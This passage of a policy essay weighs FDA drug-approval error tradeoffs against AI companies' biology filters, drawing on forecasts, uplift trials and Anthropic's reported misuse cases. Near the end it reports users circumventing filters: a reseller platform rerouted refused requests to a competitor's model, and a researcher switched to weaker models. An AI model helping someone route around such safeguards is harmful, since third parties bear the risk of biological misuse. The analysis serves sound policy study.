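If both errors harm patients, the amount of evidence the FDA should require depends on the patients' disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% probability that a useless drug will look effective by chance, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this probability should be to minimise expected harm to patients.

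Their approach has the same logic as the decision rule for AI requests. Let q be the probability, after the trial, that the drug works. Let c₁ be the cost per patient of approving a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the cost per patient of rejecting one that works. Approval is better when

q·c₂ > (1 − q)·c₁, or equivalently q > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The values of c₁ and c₂ come from a national study of the burden of disease and use a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). c₁ is 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. c₂ is the severity of the disease itself, calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, mainly because prostate cancer already has good treatments. On these figures, the FDA should approve a drug for pancreatic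 cancer once the chance that it works passes 9%, and a drug for prostate cancer once that chance passes 58%.

The full model also counts harm to people in the trial and the delay each extra participant causes. It then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total expected harm. The table shows some of the results.

| Disease | Severity | Best probability of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
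|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The journal version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), puts the best probability at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Tabarrok took the working paper as proof that the FDA is "far too conservative". In that paper, the best probability is above the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, but below it for diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These five account for about 74 million American cases in the paper's data, compared with 23 million for the other 20. The usual standard is therefore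 slightly too lax for most of the cases and far too strict for a smaller number of very sick people.

The extreme result for pancreatic cancer depends on setting c₂ equal to the severity of the disease. This generously treats an effective drug as if it removed the whole burden, although the improvement assumed in the trial is small. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, c₂ would be 0.071, almost the same as c₁, and the FDA should wait to approve the drug until it was about as likely to work as not. The result also depends on the assumption that half of all drugs entering such trials work. If only one in ten did, the optimal probability of approving an ineffective drug for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 9% with a trial of the same size.

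The model's other omissions make the FDA look less strict than it is. The agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and a useless drug has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. Tabarrok adds that the model treats the supply of new drugs as fixed, whereas expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. Both points are reasonable, and neither depends on assumptions about what officials fear.

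The FDA has begun to allow some trial designs that do not keep to a fixed false-positive rate. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the agency's draft guidance from that year, under which a company needs the FDA's agreement to use such a design and must show how it would perform in a range of scenarios. Standards could therefore differ between diseases, but the company and the FDA would still have to agree on how much harm each type of error does.

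### When patients make the losses visible

The AIDS epidemic was a test of the claim that officials ignore people who die waiting for drugs. Patients in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs they wanted and who was withholding them. *The FDA's Dr. Nos* (Cohrssen and Miller, 2016) recounts that activists stormed the FDA's headquarters and that the Reagan administration set up a committee on the approval of drugs for cancer and AIDS. Patients told the committee that they would accept greater risks because their diseases were so serious. In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of less than four months. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result or a shrinking tumour, while the company continues to test whether the drug benefits patients.

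*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats AIDS as a rare exception and argues that even then the criticism was not extreme. But the new rules also applied to other serious diseases, and cancer patients have since benefited greatly from them. The episode partly supports the incentive argument, because officials moved faster once the victims of delay were identifiable. But it refutes the stronger claim in *Drug Evaluations* that the system largely ignores the error of rejecting good drugs.

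In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a broader explanation of the FDA's caution. He argues that the agency's authority depends on its reputation with doctors, companies, politicians and patients. It is hard for the agency to reverse an approval without admitting a mistake, so protecting its reputation gives it a reason to wait for more information. Some of that waiting may help patients, since doctors can prescribe an unfamiliar drug more confidently if they trust the agency that approved it. Peltzman had considered whether official testing might similarly increase demand for new drugs, but he found that demand fell.

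Delay can also damage the FDA's reputation if the people it hurts are able to complain. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and had wealthier patient organisations. This suggests that the FDA's caution varies by disease, and that excessive delay is most likely to hurt people whose diseases get little press coverage and whose patient organisations have little money.

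Personal experience may have a similar effect on officials. Cohrssen and Miller cite a *New York Times* report that Richard Pazdur, the FDA's head of cancer drugs, became an advocate of faster approval after his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012, and that approval times fell. Congress also created a new fast route for promising drugs that year, so the shorter approval times cannot be attributed to his experience alone.

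Visible patients can also push the FDA into approving too much. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mainly affects boys, after a campaign by families and over the objections of its own reviewers. Critics of accelerated approval also cite Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which the FDA approved in 2011. Mistaken approvals do get corrected, as Tabarrok argues, but the FDA did not withdraw Makena until 2023, four years after a follow-up trial found no benefit.

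### What faster reviews gained and cost

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted a target of deciding on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

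In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also objected that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group was small and possibly unusual.

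Carpenter acknowledged mistakes in the data but kept his conclusion. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the link again in a larger analysis and showed that approvals clustered before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety*, using their own data, that the analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. All three worked at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but they had good access to the records. The link between deadlines and harm is plausible but unproven.

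By the 2000s, the complaint that American patients waited longer for drug reviews was no longer true. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, compared drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found a median total review time of 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, about 64% reached the American market first. But the study measured only the time between application and approval, so it left out the years of trials that the FDA requires before a company applies and the drugs that companies gave up on because the trials cost too much.

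In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to compare the gains and losses from the 1992 law. They estimated that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 per year. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. The comparison favours speed, but the two sides are measured differently. The gain is converted from an economic value, while the loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

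The FDA has an incentive to delay drugs, but the net effect has varied. The agency was probably too slow with some drugs in the 1970s, reviewed new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts by the 2000s, and has at times been too lenient when patients campaigned. Researchers can estimate the harm from delaying a drug that eventually reaches patients, as with timolol, by multiplying its effect in trials by the number of people who waited, though the range is open to dispute. If a company abandons a drug before testing it, there is no trial result to use, and the only available estimates come from models like Peltzman's.

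## How far the drug precedent fits AI safeguards

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation cite the FDA. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that such a system would repeat the FDA's deadly delays across the whole economy. In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for drug-style approval, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

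The United States has no such system. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that the White House's outgoing AI adviser ruled out formal licensing in July. Companies largely decide for themselves what their models withhold. The drug precedent could therefore apply either to a government approval process that holds back a whole model or to the filters that companies already use to hold back part of one.

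### Trials and comparison groups

The estimate of deaths from the beta-blocker delay started from a trial of one drug for one purpose. Companies pay for such trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the view that the public knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies this reason to find out. No comparable rule requires an AI company to show that its model helps virologists. The institute also says that companies are much less likely to make specific, testable claims about a general-purpose model, and that policymakers have focused on AI's risks and neglected whether it works.

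An AI system can be tested in a trial once someone specifies what it will be used for. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises early ideas for testing devices built on generative AI, which the FDA's centre for medical devices published in August 2026. The centre considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. It suggests assessing devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with a test of knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical work.

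A developer could adapt the second step to research. It might choose 100 of 200 vaccine laboratories at random, give them a model without the biology filter, and compare the two groups' progress after a year. The comparison would estimate b, the average benefit to a legitimate user, for vaccine design, but would probably miss rare discoveries. It would not measure harm from attackers. Drug trials can measure side effects in the same patients as benefits, but researchers cannot recruit would-be terrorists and count their attacks. They could therefore test the benefit of legitimate help more directly than the harm of misuse, if a developer were willing to run the experiment.

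Critics of the FDA could also compare America with Europe. Rival AI models differ in their refusal policies too, and DeepSeek answered the Lassa researcher where ChatGPT and Claude held back. Comparing models is less reliable, however, because users can choose their model, which few patients could do with their regulator. If researchers with sensitive projects move to permissive models, a difference in results may only reflect who uses each one. The models also differ in ability, whereas a timolol tablet is the same in America and Europe.

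Harm is even harder to compare this way. With thalidomide, Americans could compare the harm in Europe with its absence at home. But if a permissive model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would infect users of strict and permissive models alike.

Changes within one company give a cleaner comparison, because the model stays the same. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's filter, biologists whom the old filter had blocked could have reported what they could now do. US export controls also led Anthropic to suspend access to two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Nineteen days is too short to judge the effect on a vaccine, but a survey could have asked biologists whether they switched to a rival and what they couldn't do there. A provider could learn more by loosening its filter for randomly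 chosen accounts, because users then couldn't choose which group they were in.

### Who bears the harm and who can go elsewhere

A patient who takes a drug usually gets most of its benefit and bears most of its risk, so AIDS patients could reasonably ask to take greater risks than the FDA allowed. Drugs can also harm third parties, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but nearly all the victims of an AI-assisted attack are third parties. A virologist cannot accept the risk of a pandemic on everyone else's behalf, so users' willingness to take the risk is a poor guide to whether a developer should allow it.

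A patient in 1980 could do little about a drug the FDA had not approved, but a refused AI user can switch to another model within a minute. Suppose the refused help was worth $150, and 60% of refused users go elsewhere and get help 80% as good. Refused users then recover 48% of the value on average, so the forgone benefit is $78 per request. Both percentages are hard to measure because the provider sees the block but not what the user does in a rival's product, and the rival usually doesn't know the user was just refused elsewhere.

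These alternatives exist because each company sets its own policy. If a law made every provider withhold the same help, a refused researcher would be in much the same position as the patient. Attackers might still use a foreign or illegal model, and the law would then increase the forgone benefit more than the averted harm.

Drug regulation and AI safeguards also differ in which mistakes are easier to correct. A wrongly rejected drug tends to stay off the market, as Tabarrok argued, but an AI provider that keeps its blocked requests can later run them through the unfiltered model, ask experts whether the answers would have been useful or dangerous, and adjust the filter. Filtering the training data leaves no such record, and the developer would have to retrain the model to restore the removed material. Wrong permissions are harder to undo with AI. The FDA eventually withdrew Makena, but a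 provider can't take back a protocol from someone who has read it, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies.

### Who decides

An AI company has a commercial reason to avoid the excessive caution that critics see in the FDA, because it earns money when its model answers and may lose customers when it refuses. The FDA earns no sales revenue from the drugs it approves. Companies do pay for its reviews, and AI Now Institute (2024) warns that a regulator's funding can make it beholden to the industry, but the application fee is due whatever the agency decides. An AI company also has a reason to be cautious, since it could face an outcry if someone traced an attack to its model.

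The company also hears complaints about refusals. A biologist can usually see when a filter has blocked a request, and can protest or cancel a subscription, whereas many heart patients in 1980 had probably never heard of timolol. But the patients who might have benefited from the biologist's research still don't know what they lost.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, draws the opposite lesson from drug regulation. She argues that AI companies should not be the only judges of their own models, just as pharmaceutical companies have to test their products under the FDA's rules. Her argument assumes that companies are biased towards approving their own products, which is plausible, but a government body could also be biased towards approval.

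Carpenter traced the FDA's caution to its need to protect its reputation. The government's small AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has much less of a reputation to protect. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. In May President Trump postponed an order that would have given the government early access to new models on a voluntary basis, saying it "could have been a blocker" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). An agency under that kind of pressure might well approve too much. Cato Institute (2026) fears that an AI regulator would instead punish companies the government disliked, which would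 make its decisions unfair but not consistently strict or lax.

### Carpenter and Ezell on approval regulation

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell later examined whether the FDA's system could work for the most advanced AI models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator's veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. It also makes them want the regulator's good opinion, because their profits depend on future approvals. Most of the system's cost comes from the tests, not the decision.

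Their argument depends on what a regulator can observe, not on whether the FDA is too strict, which they decline to judge. Approval works for drugs because the FDA can identify the product and the company, knows which harms to look for, and can see that the company has done the tests. These conditions often don't hold for frontier AI.

A drug is a fixed molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about the same drug. But a model can acquire new risks when someone trains it further or connects it to other software, so a regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as new and which earlier results still apply to it.

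Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug reviewers know to check for liver damage, how to measure it and what tends to follow. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft, explains the difference with a formula from insurance:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, each Y is the harm from one event, and X(t) is the total harm. If the harms are independent of one another and of the number of events, the average total is the average number of events multiplied by the average harm per event. Doctors have data on both averages for liver damage. Catastrophes caused by AI have no past cases from which to estimate either, and some possible events may be ones nobody has thought of.

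Developers partly fill the gap with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that show whether a bank would survive a crisis. Both methods are biased towards dangers that people have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. In the draft, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", which means describing in detail disasters that have not yet happened. He warns against adopting the strictest possible rule merely because a scenario ends with the end of the world. A vivid scenario may help to estimate H, the size of the harm in the decision rule, but not p or u.

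The other main obstacle is enforcement. A drug that a company abandons usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Even the FDA struggles to get the studies it asks for. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had committed to.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless do not rule out approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, and scientists developed better tests over the same decades. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and reporting, and learn from them which harms to measure. Looser rules abroad would not necessarily lower standards either. European drug regulators long accepted cheaper experiments and easier standards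 than the FDA, but they moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider them stricter.

Learning gradually is risky, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, because the most severe harms may be hard to recover from. For biological misuse, developers can name the event they fear and test some of the steps towards it. This puts them in a better position than Carpenter and Ezell's general analysis suggests, though they still don't know how likely the event is.

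### Chilson's case against an FDA for AI

Chilson assumes that fear of blame would make an AI regulator as slow as he believes the FDA is. He cites the beta-blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after Europe did and then took another ten years to approve for high blood pressure and angina. He argues that delaying a general-purpose AI model could be worse because it has so many uses, and work on medical scans, drug discovery and computer security would all have to wait at once. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months, so a review of even a few months would use up much of a model's useful life.

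He adds that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, could not afford such a process. He also thinks that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech might violate the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) had already argued that an approval system's procedures would give developers enough protection even if the amendment applied.

Chilson's argument is strongest against requiring a regulator to approve a whole model before release, because that bans every use until approval. A biology filter leaves most uses alone, so it is much easier to justify.

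He is less convincing about the size of the loss. He lists what AI can do but does not estimate how much would be lost in a delay of a few months, during which users would still have the previous model. He mentions dangerous uses only briefly and proposes voluntary testing and a rapid response to concrete threats. These measures may be enough for a software flaw that engineers can fix, but a pathogen could spread before anyone responded. His conclusion therefore also depends on misuse being limited or correctable.

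Chilson wants any safety evaluation to count the benefits lost through delay. The AI Now Institute, which favours much stricter regulation, also wants evidence of benefits. As reported, at least one current proposal appears to leave benefits out. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

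### Which premises survive

| Premise of the drug argument | A company's own filter | Government approval of whole models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the patients who lose most | Carries over | Carries over |
| A trial can show what the product would have done | Weakens: possible for one use at a time | Weakens further: too many uses to test |
| Refusal leaves no good alternative | Weakens: users can try rival models | Carries over in part: only older or foreign models remain |
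| Mistaken restrictions last longer than mistaken approvals | Reverses, except when the developer removes the knowledge itself | Reverses if the harm is irreversible or the weights are public |
| Most of the risk falls on people who could choose to accept it | Reverses for catastrophic misuse | Reverses for catastrophic misuse |
| The decision-maker gains little from approval and fears blame for harm | Reverses in part: permission earns revenue, but blame remains | Depends on the agency's independence and political support |

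The premise that carries over best from drugs to AI is that nobody can identify the patients who lose most. That premise predicts too much restriction only when combined with the FDA's incentives. A future AI regulator might share those incentives, so the FDA's record is a reasonable warning about such a regulator. The record is much weaker evidence that companies' biology filters are too strict.

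## Estimating the harm of attacks that did not happen

Nobody can identify the people a safeguard has saved, or the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Decision-makers may therefore do too little to prevent attacks, because they get no credit for a disaster that didn't happen. They may also do too much, because people fear a disaster they can picture more than its probability warrants. There is good evidence for both effects, so the fact that averted attacks are invisible doesn't by itself show whether decision-makers do too little or too much.

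### Little credit for prevention

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb imagines a legislator who passes a law requiring airlines to fit every cockpit with a locked, bulletproof door. The law takes full effect on 10 September 2001. The doors prevent the next day's attacks, so nobody learns that they were needed. Airlines have paid a great deal for the doors, and their staff find them a nuisance. Voters may well throw the legislator out for wasting money, and his obituary does not mention the law.

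The story is invented, but the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found real voters behaving in much the same way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), they compared US county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness brought no measurable gain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness saved about $15 of later damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

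The $15 figure is uncertain, because places that prepare may differ from others in ways that also affect the damage, and the next dollar might save less than the average one. But the voters' indifference would make sense only if the figure were more than ten times too high. Healy and Malhotra could estimate it only because floods and storms strike some American counties every year. An official or a company that reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic has no similar record of frequent disasters to use as evidence.

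### Too much money for vivid threats

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the opposite bias in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock instead, the figures were $7 and $10. People would pay less than 50% more to avoid the shock when it was 99 times more likely. Sunstein thought that governments respond to this kind of fear and so regulate some small risks too heavily.

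The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued that the United States had done this with terrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they put the increase in domestic security spending since 2001 at more than $1 trillion over ten years, and at about $75 billion a year by the end. They then worked out how many attacks the extra spending would have to prevent. They took as their unit an attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, which they assumed would have done $100 million of damage, and supposed that the extra measures cut the risk by 45%. The spending would pay for itself only if terrorists would otherwise carry out

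$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667

such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

This argument is strong for car bombs because anyone could see that terrorists were not attempting four bombings a day. For an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, the same division gives one attack every six years. That is still far more often than most people expect an engineered pandemic, but the answer depends on a probability nobody can observe.

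Fear after September 2001 also led to some good safeguards. In an earlier paper, Stewart and Mueller estimated that the reinforced cockpit doors airlines installed cost about $800,000 per life saved, compared with about $180 million for air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. But in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Accident statistics include those deaths but not the hijackings the doors have prevented.

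In this example people gave the risk too little attention before the attack and too much after it. No engineered pandemic has happened yet, but people have lived through Covid-19 and can easily imagine one. Some of the figures they read also make them more likely to neglect probability. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% is a share of experts and doesn't measure how likely an attack is. An expert who thought AI had raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million could have answered yes.

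Correcting for either bias requires an estimate of the harm. In the decision rule for AI requests, that harm was p·u·H, where p is the share of requests that come from attackers, u is the chance that the model's help leads an attacker to cause harm, and H is the size of the harm. Experts can try to forecast the overall risk, trials can measure part of u, and the misuse that providers detect gives some idea of p.

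### Expert forecasts

Past attacks offer little to extrapolate from. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Researchers therefore ask experts for estimates. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

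| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, companies prevent users from tricking models out of their safeguards, and the law requires firms that make DNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, or about nine tenths of the increase. If such an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, the reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year. This is as close as anyone has come to a direct estimate of averted harm, but it covers both measures, so a developer can't credit the whole $8.5 billion to a biology filter. Part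 of the benefit comes from screening DNA orders, which doesn't hinder a virologist who asks a chatbot for advice.

The forecasters' record so far gives reason for caution. Most thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. On the experts' own figures, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters, the median probability was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The two groups may simply have differed, but people also seem to find a capability more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed. It's hard to say which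 reaction is the better guide to the risk.

The forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the second survey, a quarter of forecasters gave a probability of 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy used an earlier tournament of this kind to estimate the dangers of science, and argued that such forecasts are probably the best available because the participants had debated one another and had an incentive to be accurate. That may well be right, but the best available forecasts can still be poor. Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, and in this field they have had no large attacks to learn from.

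### Uplift trials

An uplift trial gives some people an AI model and others only the internet, and compares how well the two groups do. The internet-only group matters because u counts only what the model adds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early studies, in which people planned a biological attack on paper. The first had no internet-only group, so its warning that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible had little support. Later studies by the research organisation RAND (45 participants) and by OpenAI (100 participants) included one and found no statistically significant uplift.

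Newer models did better in trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), where people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to those who had used Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed, and found fewer fatal errors in their plans. But as Peppin and colleagues point out, an attacker with a plan must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. If those steps are independent, doubling the chance of success at one doubles the chance of success overall, but if the overall chance was very small to begin with, it remains very small.

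*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, everyone worked through tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it but gave no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

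Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so they do not show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

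The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks using a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants with AI than without it had reached that point. The models probably helped novices a little, but an analysis chosen after seeing disappointing results deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

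The results are quite different when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used AI to answer biology questions and write code raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied their odds of being right by about four. The 95% range for that multiplier was 2.6 to 6.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A developer who relied on this trial would conclude that u is substantial, rather than small as the laboratory trial suggests.

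Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial used models from mid-2025, and these obstacles should shrink as models make fewer mistakes and people get better at using them. The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

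Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict the result before it was known, and it surprised most of them. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%, while the generalist superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, whereas those in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon it would pass the virology test. Adjusting for general pessimism or optimism about AI would not correct both mistakes.

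Learning the result changed their view of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to suppose that a later trial found a fivefold uplift, the median rose to 0.7%. It is reasonable that the estimate rose less than fivefold, because the forecasts included laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already had the skills.

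Participants in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, so the comparison shows how much an unprotected model helps beyond the internet alone. A larger sample would not show what a safeguard averts. That would have required a third group using the same models with the classifiers switched on. The tasks were also standard techniques that biology students learn, so the estimate of 1.4 applies as much to an honest beginner as to a would-be attacker. If it is too low for one, it is probably too low for the other.

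### Cases that providers detect

Trials measure what people could do with a model, but only providers can see what users try to do. In September 2026, Anthropic published the five biology cases mentioned earlier, in which it banned researchers who had accessed Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Two of them are especially clear examples of how little we can learn about averted harm from a detected case.

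In one case, the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. The request came through a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had built a system that passed requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the research continued. Any harm averted came from the difference between Claude's help and the competitor's, and from a few days' delay.

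In the other case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. This is better evidence that a safeguard reduced uplift. Whether it also reduced harm depends on the purpose of the research, which could help identify a dangerous natural strain early or help someone create a dangerous one.

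Kristian Andersen, an evolutionary virologist at Scripps Research, objected that much of the work in the five cases was basic biology. Anthropic itself calls the people involved working scientists and acknowledges that their research had legitimate uses. The disagreement is about what to infer from the circumstances, namely links with military or state institutions and the users' efforts to hide who they were. The hiding is weak evidence, because anyone in those countries had to hide their location to use Claude, whatever their research was about. The fifth case is more suspicious, because the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, though a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished work.

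Outside experts cannot settle the matter, because the company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the specific agents and techniques. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld these details partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. That is fair to the scientists, who may have done nothing wrong, but readers have to rely on the company's summary of cases that support its argument for allowing only trusted users access.

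A count of cases is hard to interpret without a denominator, and Anthropic gives a partial one. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, whose users it already had reason to watch, and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of which looked like ordinary civilian science. The search doesn't give a value for p, because it covered only these institutions and a careful attacker would avoid leaving signs that the company could find. Anthropic says that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats enabled by Claude.

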